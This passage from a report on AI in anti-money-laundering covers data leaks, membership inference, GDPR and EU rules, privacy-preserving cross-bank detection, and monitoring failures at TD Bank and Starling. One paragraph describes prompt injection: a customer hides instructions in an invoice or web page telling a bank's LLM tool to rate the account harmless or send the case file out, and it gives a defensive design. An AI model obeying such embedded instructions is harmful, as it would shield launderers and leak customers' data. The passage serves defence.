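If each of these seven copies independently has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁷ = 6.8%. Real copies are not independent, because one administrator's password may open several of them. This makes a leak somewhat less likely than the formula suggests, but a single leak then exposes more.

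### Leaked reports and stolen logins

One well-documented leak of suspicious activity reports came from an insider and did not involve AI. Natalie Mayflower Sours Edwards was a senior adviser at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the American FIU. Between October 2017 and October 2018, she passed reports to a journalist, whose news organisation used them in about 12 articles. According to *Former Senior FinCEN Employee Sentenced To Six Months In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, Edwards had access to the reports, saved them with thousands of other files on a flash drive that FinCEN had provided, and sent photographs of them through an encrypted messaging app.

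Some see the leak as more than an abuse of trust. OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, calls Edwards a whistleblower in *FinCEN Files Whistleblower Handed 6 Month Sentence* (2021) and reports that the leaked material covered more than $2 trillion in suspicious transfers.

FinCEN reported another incident in November 2026, when an intruder gained access to some of its systems. Otto (2026) notes in *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline* that the agency has not explained how, so it is unknown whether AI played a part. Greig (2026) reports in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* that investigators have found no evidence of a breach of the Bank Secrecy Act database, which holds the reports. The law requires banks to supply this copy of their customers' data, but they have no control over its security.

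Outsiders can also pose as someone the bank trusts. A breach at the digital bank Revolut started with a stolen government password and affected about 680 customers (Pape, 2026, *Revolut's breach began with a stolen government password*). The attackers used false official requests, according to PYMNTS's *Revolut and Fed Incidents Expose New Risks Inside Banking's Trust System* (2026). Teams that investigate money laundering also answer requests from the authorities, so they need a second way to verify the sender.

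### Breaches at suppliers

Suppliers were the main route into banking data in 2025, according to American Banker's *The seven largest banking data breaches of 2025*. One weak supplier can expose many institutions at once. Martin (2026) reports in *Dozens of credit unions hit by supplier breach that went unnoticed* that in October 2026, hackers exploited a flaw at the software company Wellington IT and reached payment details of members of more than 40 Irish credit unions.

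Sumsub, which checks identities for financial firms, took about 18 months to detect a breach of its internal support system. In July 2024, an attacker gained access by sending a malicious attachment through a customer-support platform. The company reported in its *Security Incident Update* (Sumsub, 2026) that the exposed data were mostly names, with some email addresses and phone numbers. Sumsub detected the breach on 22 January 2026 and told its clients on 2 February, according to the *Security Notice* from Ndax, a crypto exchange that used its services. As Sumsub describes it, this was a conventional attack on a support system and did not depend on a flaw in an AI model.

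Watchlists can also leak. Records in World-Check, a commercial database that banks use to look up customers, can include bank account numbers and the reasons why someone is listed, according to Tech Monitor. In 2024, a hacker group said it had stolen 5.3 million of these records from a Singapore-based company with access to the database (Security Affairs, *Hackers threaten to leak a copy of the World-Check database*). In 2016, a third party left an older copy open to anyone who knew its web address (Fortune, 2016).

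Stored identity documents are an attractive target for hackers. Whittaker (2026) reports in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* that IDScan, which checks identity documents, estimated that hackers had stolen 13 to 15 million driving licences. IDScan's clients include entertainment venues and car rental firms. Banks' suppliers may hold similar scans, and keeping them after a check is complete increases the number a thief can steal.

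*AI-linked hacks hit Korean banks through loan-agent sites* (Pape, 2026) describes break-ins at South Korean banks. Investigators suspected that the attackers had used AI, but the apparent security failures were ordinary.

### What a trained model can reveal

A model may leak information about its training data even if nobody steals the data. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was used for training. Models often fit their training examples more closely than new ones, so the attacker enters the person's details and compares the model's confidence with that of similar models trained without that record. An unusually close fit suggests that the record was in the training data.

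For many monitoring models, learning that a person's data was used in training reveals little more than that the person is a customer. It is more serious if the bank trained the model only on customers whom staff had investigated, because it then reveals that the person was investigated. Training only on these customers does, however, avoid labelling unreviewed customers as innocent.

Suppose a bank trained its model on 2,400 investigated customers out of 100,000. An attack that tries to identify them correctly picks out 10% of them and wrongly picks out 1% of the other customers. That is 240 correct identifications and 976 wrong ones, so only about 20% are right. A stricter version picks out 5% of the investigated customers and 0.1% of the others. That is 120 correct identifications and about 98 wrong ones, so about 55% are right. An attack that misses almost all the investigated customers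 can still expose a few, often those with unusual records.

The bank can make such attacks harder by hiding exact scores or by adding random noise during training. One formal method, differential privacy, limits how much any single record can affect the model. In its simplest form it guarantees that

attack's recall ≤ eᶜ × attack's false positive rate,

where c is a privacy setting chosen by the bank. With c = 1, an attack that wrongly picks out 1% of the other customers can recognise at most 2.7% of those in the training data. The noise also makes the model less accurate, and rare patterns such as laundering are the easiest to lose.

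An attacker needs access to the model and detailed information about the target, so insiders, suppliers and other banks that share the model are better placed to carry out an attack than strangers. None of the breaches described above required such an attack.

### Language models and case files

Staff can expose far more by giving customer data to an LLM. CB Financial Services' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the American securities regulator, says that its subsidiary Community Bank in Pennsylvania discovered on 5 May 2026 that someone had handled customer information in an unauthorised AI application. The disclosed data included names, social security numbers and dates of birth. The filing does not mention anti-money-laundering work, but an analyst's case file contains the same kinds of data.

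Pape (2026) reports in *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach* that an employee uploaded customer data to an outside vendor's AI tool. According to the bank, it contacted the vendor in time to keep the data out of any model's training. If so, no model memorised them, but the vendor still received the data. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, recommends software that blocks uploads to unapproved AI tools, a list of approved vendors and contracts that restrict training on customer data.

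Approved tools can also expose customer data. An assistant that searches old cases may quote one customer's file to an analyst who has no reason to see it. If a bank trains an LLM on past reports, the model may memorise passages and repeat them. It is safest to assume that anyone who can use such a model can read parts of those reports.

LLMs also cannot reliably distinguish their instructions from the text they are asked to read. A customer under investigation could hide an instruction in an invoice or on a web page, telling the tool to rate the account as harmless or to send the case file elsewhere. Agents that search the news or gather other outside information are exposed to this risk because they read material written by strangers. The tool can send the file out only if it has a way to do so, such as email or web access. A safer design uses a separate component to read outside documents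 and gives it neither the case file nor a way to send messages. Even then, an ordinary news search passes the customer's name to the search provider.

### Duties under EU data-protection law

The GDPR applies to all these copies when a bank in the EU handles personal data, and the bank needs a legal basis for each use. For monitoring, the basis is normally the bank's legal obligation to look for money laundering. The basis for training a model is less obvious, because the law requires monitoring but not machine learning. The bank should therefore be able to explain why it needs real customer records for training.

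A bank must also respect purpose limitation, which means using data only for compatible purposes. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation is stricter. Its *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (European Union, 2024) allows banks to use data processed under the regulation only to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing, and prohibits any commercial use. A bank could not, for example, use its monitoring scores to choose customers for a marketing campaign. The regulation applies from 10 July 2027, as Nonnemann notes in *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing*.

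The same article allows banks to process sensitive data and criminal records where this is "strictly necessary". They must inform customers, use reliable and up-to-date sources, keep the data highly secure and avoid discriminatory decisions. For criminal records, they must also distinguish between allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions. A model with a single yes-or-no field for "linked to crime" would lose that distinction. The article permits this processing to prevent money laundering, but does not make clear whether banks may also use the data to audit fairness.

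Minimisation means using no more data than the purpose requires. Article 76 also restricts AI systems used for decisions to data obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer due diligence, which includes monitoring the account. That probably excludes data a bank collected for marketing.

*Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 of the European Parliament and of the Council* generally requires banks to keep records for five years after the customer relationship ends and then delete them, unless an authority requires a longer period (European Union, 2024). Deleting a record does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it, so the bank has to retrain the model without the record to remove that influence.

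The GDPR also requires a bank to carry out an impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. In the assessment, the bank describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and its safeguards. If a high risk remains, the bank has to consult the data protection authority before going ahead. An assessment that covers only the live system would miss most of the copies in the table.

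### The right of access and the secret report

Under the GDPR, customers can ask for a copy of the personal data a bank holds about them. But a bank in the EU must not tell customers that it has reported them or is analysing their transactions for a possible report. The GDPR allows legislation to restrict the right of access for such reasons.

If a customer whom the bank has reported for suspected money laundering asks for all his data, the bank can give him his identity documents, his payments and his answers to its questions. It has to withhold the report and any notes that would reveal it. If the bank wrote "we have withheld some documents" only to customers it had reported, they could infer that they had been reported. It therefore needs one standard reply for everyone, which neither confirms nor denies that such documents exist. It also has to store reports separately, so that an automatic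 export of the customer's file does not include them.

Risk scores are harder to classify because a general rating such as "medium" may reveal little, but a sudden high score could show that an analysis is under way. Article 76 entitles customers to an explanation of certain automated decisions, except in relation to a report. In Belgium, the data protection authority can check the file for the customer, who does not learn what it contains.

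FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four banking regulators, explains that US secrecy rules cover a report and its existence but not the underlying facts. A bank may ask where money came from, or tell a customer that it is closing an account because of suspected fraud, even if a well-informed customer could guess that a report exists. The statement has no force in the EU, where the disclosure ban also covers the analysis itself. But European banks can also ask about a payment without mentioning a report, so the ban is a weak reason to refuse all explanation.

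### EU rules for technology suppliers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and most other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. Under DORA, a bank remains responsible for its legal duties when it hands work to a supplier. It must keep a register of its technology contracts, and each contract must state where the supplier will process data, how it will protect them and how the bank will get them back. For critical or important functions, the bank also needs inspection rights and a plan for leaving the supplier. Banks must report major technology incidents to their supervisor.

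DORA also lets European supervisors oversee the most important technology suppliers directly. This helps because a single bank has little power over a large cloud company.

Contracts and registers cannot prevent every breach. The World-Check records were reportedly stolen from a company that had legitimate access to them, so a bank also has to know who its suppliers share data with. A supplier can only report a breach it has noticed, as Sumsub's case illustrates, although that case concerned a Canadian client. When an employee uses an unapproved AI application, its provider becomes a supplier that is missing from the bank's register.

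### Which safeguards reduce which exposure

| Safeguard | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer fields | The damage from a leak of any copy | Sensitive facts in the remaining payments |
| Pseudonyms | Casual reading of training and test data | Identification from payment patterns |
| Encryption | Theft of disks, backups and data in transit | Anyone with a valid login |
| Separated access | What one insider or stolen password can reach | People who need the whole file |
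| Logs | Unnoticed misuse | Data already taken before anyone reads the log |
| Deletion | Theft of old records | Copies at suppliers and traces in models |
| Models on the bank's own machines | Reading of prompts by an outside vendor | Insiders and instructions hidden in documents |

Using fewer fields is the only safeguard in the table that protects every copy of the data. A bank can test how much each field improves detection and remove those that add little. Payment descriptions are harder to judge because they may reveal a customer's religion but also contain clues to money laundering, such as "loan part 1". The bank could extract a few categories, such as "loan", and leave the full text out of the training data.

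Pseudonyms replace names and account numbers with codes. If the codes come from a scrambling formula alone, someone who knows the formula can recover Dutch account numbers, which have ten digits, by scrambling all ten billion possibilities for a bank and looking up the matches. Adding a secret key prevents this as long as the key stays secret. But the codes have to remain the same across payments so that the model can follow money between accounts, and the pattern of payments can itself identify someone. Suppose an attacker knows of two payments by a customer, each of a kind that one in 1,000 customers made. Among 1,000,000 customers, only about one other person would match both by chance. A third such payment almost always leaves only the customer. For the bank, which can reverse the codes, these data remain personal data under the GDPR.

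Encryption would not have stopped Edwards, who was entitled to open the reports. Limiting each employee to assigned cases would have reduced the number of files Edwards could open, and an alarm for bulk copying might have detected the copying to the flash drive. Neither measure can stop someone from photographing a report on a screen. Access logs also need protection, because a record of who opened which report shows which customers the bank has reported.

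Running an LLM on the bank's own machines keeps case files away from an outside vendor, but makes the bank responsible for security updates and access controls. It also limits the choice of models. In Huyut's sanctions test, the open models, which are of the kind a bank can run itself, wrongly dismissed some true matches. A bank that chooses a weaker model for privacy may miss more of them. A bank that uses an outside vendor can remove names from prompts before sending them and require the vendor to delete the text afterwards, but the payments left in the prompt may still identify the customer.

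## Detecting laundering across banks without pooling customer records

A bank can only monitor payments that involve its own accounts, so launderers can hide a scheme by spreading it over several banks. Suppose a firm with account A at bank 1 sends €50,000 to account B at bank 2. The owner of B sends €49,000 to account C at bank 3, and the owner of C pays €48,000 back to A. The money has returned to the firm, minus the €2,000 that the owners of B and C kept, and now looks like income from an unrelated business.

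| Payment | Bank 1 | Bank 2 | Bank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Visible | Visible | Hidden |
| B to C | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| C to A | Visible | Hidden | Visible |

When launderers move money in a loop through several banks, each bank sees only a customer who receives money and pays out a similar sum, as many honest firms do. Merging the banks' records would reveal the loop, but it would also put the payments of millions of innocent customers in one place. Four techniques let banks learn from each other's data without handing over readable records.

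### Federated learning

In federated learning, banks train one shared model while each keeps its own records. A coordinator sends every bank the same starting model. Each bank trains it on its own customers and sends back the changed parameters, which are the numbers inside the model. The coordinator averages them, gives more weight to banks with more data, and sends out the result for the next round. For three banks, the update is

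w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃),

where w₁ is bank 1's value for a parameter and n₁ is the number of records it trained on. If banks with 600,000, 300,000 and 100,000 records arrive at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the new value is 0.35. This only works if all banks describe payments by the same features, as *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* points out.

The coordinator and the other banks never receive the records, but the parameters contain traces of them. *DPxFin* (Kanagavelu, Nepal and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack called TabLeak, which shows that tabular data such as payment records can leak during federated learning.

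Federated learning does not connect the payments either. Bank 1 gets a model trained on other banks' past cases, but can still apply it only to the two payments it sees.

### Secure multiparty computation

Secure multiparty computation lets several banks calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Suppose three banks want to know how many payments their customers sent to a certain account in total, and their separate counts are 4, 7 and 2. Each bank splits its count into three random-looking shares, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. The banks use only the last two digits of any sum, so the first bank can split 4 into 31, 58 and 15, which add up to 104.

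| | Share for bank 1 | Share for bank 2 | Share for bank 3 | Secret number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From bank 1 | 31 | 58 | 15 | 4 |
| From bank 2 | 62 | 20 | 25 | 7 |
| From bank 3 | 44 | 9 | 49 | 2 |
| Last two digits of the sum | 37 | 87 | 89 | 13 |

Each bank publishes the sum of the shares it holds. Those sums add up to 213, so the total is 13, and no bank has seen another's number.

The result can still leak information. A technical report by the ITU (2023), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, treats protecting the inputs and preventing leaks through the result as separate properties. If banks 2 and 3 work together, they can subtract their own numbers from the total of 13 and learn that bank 1's number was 4. With only two banks, the total always reveals each bank's number to the other, so they need to compute something less revealing than a sum. *Big Data Privacy in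 Emerging Market Fintech and Financial Services* (2023) describes research in which two Dutch banks used the technique to look for laundering.

### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers that it cannot read. In *Privacy-Preserving GNN Inference on Financial Transaction Graphs via Homomorphic Encryption*, Bilgi, Mutluergil and colleagues (2026) use it to run a graph neural network.

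1. A bank that suspects one of its payments asks a central server to assess it.
2. The server selects nearby payments from a map of which accounts have paid each other.
3. The banks that hold those payments encrypt the details, such as amount and time, with the first bank's public key and send them to the server.
4. The server runs the model on the encrypted details and returns an encrypted score, which only the first bank can decrypt.

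The server sees the whole map but not the amounts or the score, and pseudonyms only partly hide whose accounts are on the map. The design also relies on the server to follow the rules. If the server passed the encrypted details to the first bank, that bank could use its key to read the other banks' data.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy can protect a published figure as well as a trained model, again by adding random noise. Suppose a bank wants to publish that an account received 40 payments. Adding or removing one payment changes the count by at most 1, so the count has a sensitivity of 1. The bank also chooses a privacy setting ε, where a lower value means stronger protection. It then draws noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off equally on both sides, with

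scale = sensitivity / ε.

With ε = 0.5, the noise has a scale of 2. The probability that the noise exceeds t in either direction is e^(−t/2), so the published count will be within 6 of the true count about 95% of the time. Any given result is at most e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely with a particular payment in the data as without it.

This protects one payment, which may not be enough. To hide a customer who could have made up to 20 of the payments, the bank needs a sensitivity of 20. The noise scale is then 40, as large as the count itself. Publishing more counts also weakens the protection. After three counts with fresh noise, the limit rises from 1.65 to e^1.5 ≈ 4.5.

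In federated learning, banks can add noise to their model updates. In a method by Kanagavelu and colleagues, banks whose updates are close to the average can add as little as a fifth of the usual noise, and their updates get more weight. In each round, the bank furthest from the average gets a weight of zero. This may exclude a faulty model, but it could also exclude a small bank whose updates differ because it serves migrants or charities.

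### Testing on invented payments

Most research on these techniques uses synthetic data, which consists of invented records that imitate real ones. Banks could also exchange synthetic data instead of customer records, but a customer may be recognisable if the invented records imitate the real ones too closely.

*Project Aurora*, whose first phase ended in 2023, simulated two months of payments covering 155,250 people and businesses, 29 financial institutions and six countries. The BIS Innovation Hub, a unit of the Bank for International Settlements (which central banks own), ran the project. The team based normal behaviour on patterns in real payments, then added laundering schemes lasting at most 14 days. No data were missing, and every institution used the same format.

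Such data cannot show how well a model finds schemes that last for months or that the designers did not think of. The models also learn from perfect labels, which real banks lack.

Careless data preparation adds further problems. Kanagavelu and colleagues used IBM's simulated payments, about 0.1% of which are laundering. They generated extra laundering cases, expanding the data from about 5 million to more than 7.5 million records, before setting aside a fifth for testing. Laundering therefore made up roughly a third of the test data, so the results are weak evidence of how well the system would perform at a bank.

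### What Project Aurora found

Aurora compared banks working alone with several ways of working together. In the shared pools, the project team encrypted account identifiers and added noise to the payment data. The table shows the best model for each arrangement, with its false positives compared with those from fixed rules at separate banks.

| Arrangement | Launderers found | Cut in false positives |
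|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, each bank alone | Up to 25% | None (baseline) |
| Machine learning, each bank alone | More than twice as many | About 40% |
| Federated learning between banks | Just under 70% | 40% |
| One pool per country | About 60% | Close to 80% |
| National pools linked by federated learning | 70% | Over 75% |
| One cross-border pool | About 75% | 80% |

The BIS Innovation Hub advertises that its project found up to three times as many launderers, with up to 80% fewer false positives. But much of the gain in detection comes from replacing rules with machine learning, which a bank can do alone. Federated learning between banks found more launderers than machine learning at a single bank, but it didn't reduce false positives any further and could miss links between launderers at different banks. The percentages are also rough. According to the project's summary, federated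 learning found twice as many launderers as the rules did, but the figures above suggest almost three times as many.

The protection reduced accuracy somewhat, since a graph neural network using unprotected cross-border data found about 80% of the launderers. The team had first tried to encrypt everything, but the encrypted data were too large even for a distributed system with up to 70 GB of memory.

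Aurora's report argues that leaving out gender and other demographic data reduces the risk of bias, but cross-border payments can still act as a proxy for migration background.

### Newer experiments with federated models

In *Federated Layer-Wise Exchange for Cross-Client Money Laundering Pattern Detection*, Ceydeli, Wang and Atasu (2026) tested how much of the missing view of a payment network banks can recover. They split an artificial network between 15 participants and looked for seven patterns, including loops of two to six payments. In some versions, the participants exchanged "account states", the intermediate numbers that a graph neural network computes for each account, along with the corrections needed for training. The researchers scored detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all alert thresholds.

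| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Each participant alone | 71% |
| Ordinary federated learning | 74% |
| Ordinary federated learning with account states | 85% |
| Averaging after every training step | 92% |
| Averaging after every step with account states | 94% |
| All data in one place | 97% |

Ordinary federated learning closed only a small part of the performance gap between working alone and pooling the data. Averaging after every step closed most of it, but requires banks to communicate constantly. Exchanging account states was less reliable on IBM's more realistic data, where combining it with ordinary federated learning lowered performance at both 3 and 50 participants.

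Banks may be able to recover much of the missing information about accounts at other banks from their own records. Both banks record a payment between them, so each bank already knows about every payment between its own customers and an outside account. *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering* (Losavio, Fenoglio and colleagues, 2026) used these records in a test on IBM's simulated banks. The banks were divided into 4 to 32 groups, and each group estimated the state of outside accounts from the payments it could see. With four groups, this raised the F1 score by a median of 0.275 compared with discarding payments between groups. Adding two numbers per outside account, its total incoming and total outgoing payments, often made the results as good as or better than those of a model trained on all the data.

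Losavio and colleagues then tested in separate simulations whether the shared information stayed useful after adding noise. Counts remained useful in a task where the number of payments mattered. Sharing the exact count improved the precision–recall score by 0.047, and sharing a noisy count with strong privacy protection (ε = 0.1) still improved it by 0.042. Account states lost their usefulness. In one setting, noise turned a gain of 0.147 into a loss even at an ε of about 195, which is so high that it guarantees practically no privacy.

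This is a problem for finding the loop between banks 1, 2 and 3, because the information best suited to finding loops is also the hardest to protect. In the IBM data, exact account states helped most with circular flows, because the payment that closes the circle may be hidden from the bank looking for it. Counts mainly helped with patterns in which many accounts pay into one. The privacy guarantees also do not cover the model updates that the banks exchange during training.

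### What encrypted detection costs

Bilgi and colleagues assessed one payment in 5.31 seconds on a single consumer graphics card, or 1.65 seconds per payment in batches of 16. These times exclude encryption by the banks, decryption, network traffic and the conversion of the encrypted data into the layout the server needs.

At 1.65 seconds per payment, one card would need about 97 days to assess the 5 million payments in IBM's dataset, which covers only 18 days. The design is more practical as a second check on payments that a bank already suspects. A thousand of those would take about an hour and a half, even if assessed one at a time. But if no bank suspects a payment in the three-bank loop, none would send a query.

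The effect on accuracy is less clear than the reported "near-zero accuracy loss" suggests. Encrypted calculation cannot use some standard functions, so the researchers replaced them with approximations and retrained the model. One retrained model reached an F1 score of 64.7%, above the original's average of 63.7%, but the retrained models averaged 60.9% across three training runs and kept about 93% of their original scores.

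The encrypted and unencrypted versions of the retrained model agreed on all but 15 of 2,000 test payments (99.25%). If 0.1% of those payments were laundering, as in the full dataset, the test included only about two cases, so the high agreement is weak evidence that encryption preserves the model's ability to detect laundering.

### Which projects used real payments

The results above all come from simulations, but researchers have also worked with real records. *Keep Compliance in a Pseudonymous World* (2026) cites a study that trained a federated model on transactions from five Japanese banks and found fraud that single banks had missed. This supports the idea that banks can detect more by training a model together, but fraud is easier to label than laundering because victims complain.

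Singapore's central bank has developed COSMIC, a platform on which banks share information about possible laundering. According to *Privacy-Preserving Graph-Based Machine Learning with Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering* (2024), COSMIC uses rule-based monitoring. The BIS Innovation Hub began a second phase of Aurora in 2025 and aims to run tests with real data.

### The rise and end of Transaction Monitoring Netherlands

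Dutch banks tried to monitor payments jointly on a national scale. In September 2019, ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank announced a study of whether they could do this. In July 2020, they founded a company, Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL). The five banks together handled 9.8 billion payments a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light*.

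TMNL was meant to look for unusual patterns that no single bank could see. *Dutch Banks Forge Ahead with Joint Transaction Monitoring* (2020) reports that it planned to start with corporate clients and to use AI. According to Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020), the banks were counting on a change in Dutch law to permit collective monitoring, so the project carried a legal risk from the start. In 2023 TMNL opened its membership to other banks (AML Intelligence, 2023).

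The new EU anti-money-laundering regulation ended the project. In February 2024, Het Financieele Dagblad revealed that TMNL could not continue in its existing form (Mondaq, *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*). In July the banks decided to wind it down because they considered its model incompatible with the regulation, and said they would look for one that complied (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*). The banks gave a legal reason for the closure, so it is not evidence that joint monitoring fails to detect laundering.

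### What the EU will allow from 2027

Article 75 of the regulation allows banks to exchange customer information in "partnerships for information sharing". It sets several conditions.

- Members must notify their supervisors and assess the effect on data protection. The supervisors check the safeguards before the partnership starts.
- Members may share only what is strictly necessary. The information must concern customers linked to a higher risk, or customers about whom a bank needs more information to determine the risk.
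- Members must record every exchange and protect the data, for example with pseudonyms.
- They may share information generated by AI only if people have adequately overseen the process.
- A bank may not rely on shared information alone. It must make its own assessment before it refuses or drops a customer.

The limit on which customers a partnership may discuss probably explains the conflict with TMNL, which was meant to screen all transfers. The limit also makes the three-bank loop harder to find, because each bank sees a customer who seems ordinary and may have no grounds for sharing anything.

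Encryption may not avoid these limits. Aurora's report notes that encrypted personal data may legally count as pseudonymous rather than anonymous, because someone with the key can still identify the customer, and it calls for legal clarity.

Data-protection authorities objected to broad data sharing. In 2022, the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned that a bill to permit joint monitoring would make mass surveillance by banks possible. In 2023, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, objected to data-sharing provisions in a draft of the regulation. It questioned whether they were necessary and proportionate, and warned that customers could be blacklisted and lose access to financial services.

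### Could one bank's mistake close accounts everywhere?

Suppose an innocent customer has accounts at three banks, and each bank has a 1% chance of wrongly closing an account. If the banks' mistakes are independent, the customer has a one in a million chance of losing all three accounts. If the banks share suspicions and always follow each other, a single mistake closes all three, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%. If each of the other two banks follows only half the time, the chance is still about 0.7%. Real mistakes are correlated even without sharing, because banks use similar risk factors, but copying each other's decisions would make the correlation much stronger.

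Banks may also mistake a repeated suspicion for new evidence. In the earlier example of a system with 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate, about 4% of alerts were correct. If a second bank with the same system raises an alert on independent evidence, the probability that the customer is a launderer rises to about 62%. But if the second bank raises its alert because it heard about the first, the probability stays at about 4%. A bank that cannot tell where a suspicion came from could therefore overestimate the risk about sixteenfold.

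The danger to customers depends on what banks share. A federated model can spread one bank's skewed labels to the others and raise risk scores for a whole group of customers, but it does not pass on suspicions about named customers. A partnership that exchanges names and suspicions can harm a particular person directly.

Requiring each bank to make its own assessment addresses this danger, but the safeguard may be weak in practice. Aurora's report acknowledges that banks sometimes drop customers when the costs and risks outweigh the profit. A bank that receives a warning about a small customer may find it cheaper to close the account than to investigate. None of the experiments measured how often this would happen.

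Secrecy makes such mistakes hard to correct, because customers cannot dispute a suspicion they do not know about. A partnership could reduce the harm by sharing the facts behind a suspicion along with its original source, so that other banks can judge the evidence and avoid counting it twice. If the first bank later clears the customer, it should tell every bank that received the warning.

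## Connecting models to older bank systems

A model can only score the payments that reach it. In many banks, a payment first passes through several older programs. An error in any of them can keep the payment from reaching the model or change its details, while everything else keeps running normally.

### One payment's route to the model

Suppose the small builder receives the first "loan part 1" transfer, of €10,000, on a Monday afternoon and withdraws €2,000 in cash that evening. Both transactions first appear in the account ledger, the system that keeps customers' balances. In a typical older setup, a program copies the day's transactions into a file overnight, selecting them by a code for the type of transaction. If the bank later launched instant payments under a new code and nobody added that code to the program, the file omits every instant payment. Nobody complains, because customers'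 balances are still correct.

With the overnight file, the bank also gets its score on Tuesday at the earliest, after the cash has gone. This delay is usually acceptable for monitoring, because banks have weeks to file a report, but not for sanctions screening, where the bank has to stop a forbidden payment before it leaves.

A conversion program then rewrites the file in the format the monitoring software expects. An older format may have room for only 35 characters of a name. A listed name of 42 characters would lose seven, which lowers its edit-distance similarity to 1 − 7/42 = 83%, so a screening threshold of 85% would miss it. The program also translates codes, and if it has no entry for a sender's country, it may fill in the bank's own country, so that a foreign transfer is recorded as domestic.

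The converted records go into a data store, which links them to customers. The builder may appear there twice, once as a private person and once as a firm. If 13 of the 25 cash withdrawals are linked to one record and 12 to the other, the model scores two customers who withdrew €26,000 and €24,000 instead of one who withdrew €50,000. The store may also contain an old copy of a sanctions list, in which case screening runs as usual but misses everyone added since that copy was made.

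Finally, the model calculates a score, and a case-management system passes alerts to analysts. Cases can be lost at this stage too. Merrill Lynch, the brokerage arm of Bank of America, used software that grouped alerts and gave each group a risk score, but the firm investigated only groups that scored 20 or more. Its own analyses had shown since at least April 2020 that some lower-scoring groups would have led to suspicious activity reports. It kept the threshold until December 2023, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026). Merrill settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing.

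### How a missing channel distorts recall

Suppose a bank's customers commit 1,000 laundering offences, and 200 of them pass through a payment channel that never reaches the model. The model finds 80% of the other 800, which is 640 cases. The bank measures a recall of 640/800 = 80%, but the true figure is 640/1,000 = 64%. If c is the share of cases that reach the model and r is its recall among those cases, then

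true recall = c × r.

Connecting the missing channel would let the model find 160 more cases if it also caught 80% of those in that channel. A perfect model for the existing channels would find the same number of extra cases. No model is perfect, so a bank with a gap this size will usually gain more from fixing the feed than from improving the model.

The gap may also grow if launderers learn which channel the model does not cover. If they moved 40% of cases to that channel, even a better model with 90% recall on the remaining cases would find only 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of all cases. Reviewing a sample of customers without alerts would not reveal the gap if the bank drew both the sample and the payment histories from the same incomplete data store.

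### TD Bank's missing transaction codes

FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) against TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, is the most detailed account of such a gap. It covers 2012 to May 2024. TD Bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements with the Justice Department but neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's other findings.

The bank had installed its monitoring system in 2008 with the vendor's standard rules and had not considered whether they suited its products. Because the system lacked the necessary transaction codes, it did not monitor 98% of domestic payments through ACH, the network that American banks use for wages, bills and some payment apps. It also missed about half of funds transfers and nearly all "monetary instruments", which include cheques.

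In 2012, the bank's employees proposed a rule for domestic ACH payments, but a senior manager rejected it. A 2017 internal assessment correctly recorded that nobody was monitoring these payments. Later assessments wrongly listed ACH as covered, although the system monitored only the small international part. FinCEN attributed this error to the bank's failure to map or test which payments the system covered.

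Some payments that did reach the system had the wrong details. In June 2023, 7.31% of outgoing international wires had "US" in the country field instead of their real destination, so rules for high-risk countries missed them. The bank believed the error might be ten years old. In 2013, because of poor data, the bank also switched off two rules meant to detect funnel accounts, which take in cash in one region and pay it out soon afterwards in another. It intended this to be temporary, but one of the rules was still off seven or eight years later.

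Faulty links between accounts and customer identifiers also left about 5.2 million accounts, belonging to more than 2.5 million customers, without a risk score. Staff had separately found 1.6 million customers whom the bank had never scored. A small sample suggested that more than 200,000 of them might be high-risk, but a committee of senior executives recommended against any work specific to this group, partly because it would compete with other projects.

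The U.S. Department of Justice calculated that 92% of TD Bank's total transaction volume went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024, a gap of about $18.3 trillion. The percentage probably counts transactions, not dollars. The bank's comparison showed that a new system would cover $220 billion more per month, an increase of 123%. That implies the old system covered about $180 billion a month, so it missed a little over half by value.

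The Justice Department found that TD Bank had intentionally excluded domestic ACH payments and most cheques from monitoring, so the gaps were not all technical faults. The bank blamed technology for the slow pace of change, but FinCEN concluded that the root causes were severe underinvestment and a piecemeal approach. According to FinCEN, the bank failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion. FinCEN imposed a $1.3 billion penalty, and the total across all agencies was $3.1 billion (ABA Banking Journal, *TD Bank agrees to pay $3.1 billion to resolve AML allegations*, 2024).

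### Starling's 39 names

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)'s *Final Notice* (2024) describes a sanctions screening error at Starling Bank, a British digital bank, that lasted five and a half years. From July 2017, a wrong setting made the software compare individual customers only with the 39 people on the British list, out of 3,088, who had British citizenship or residence.
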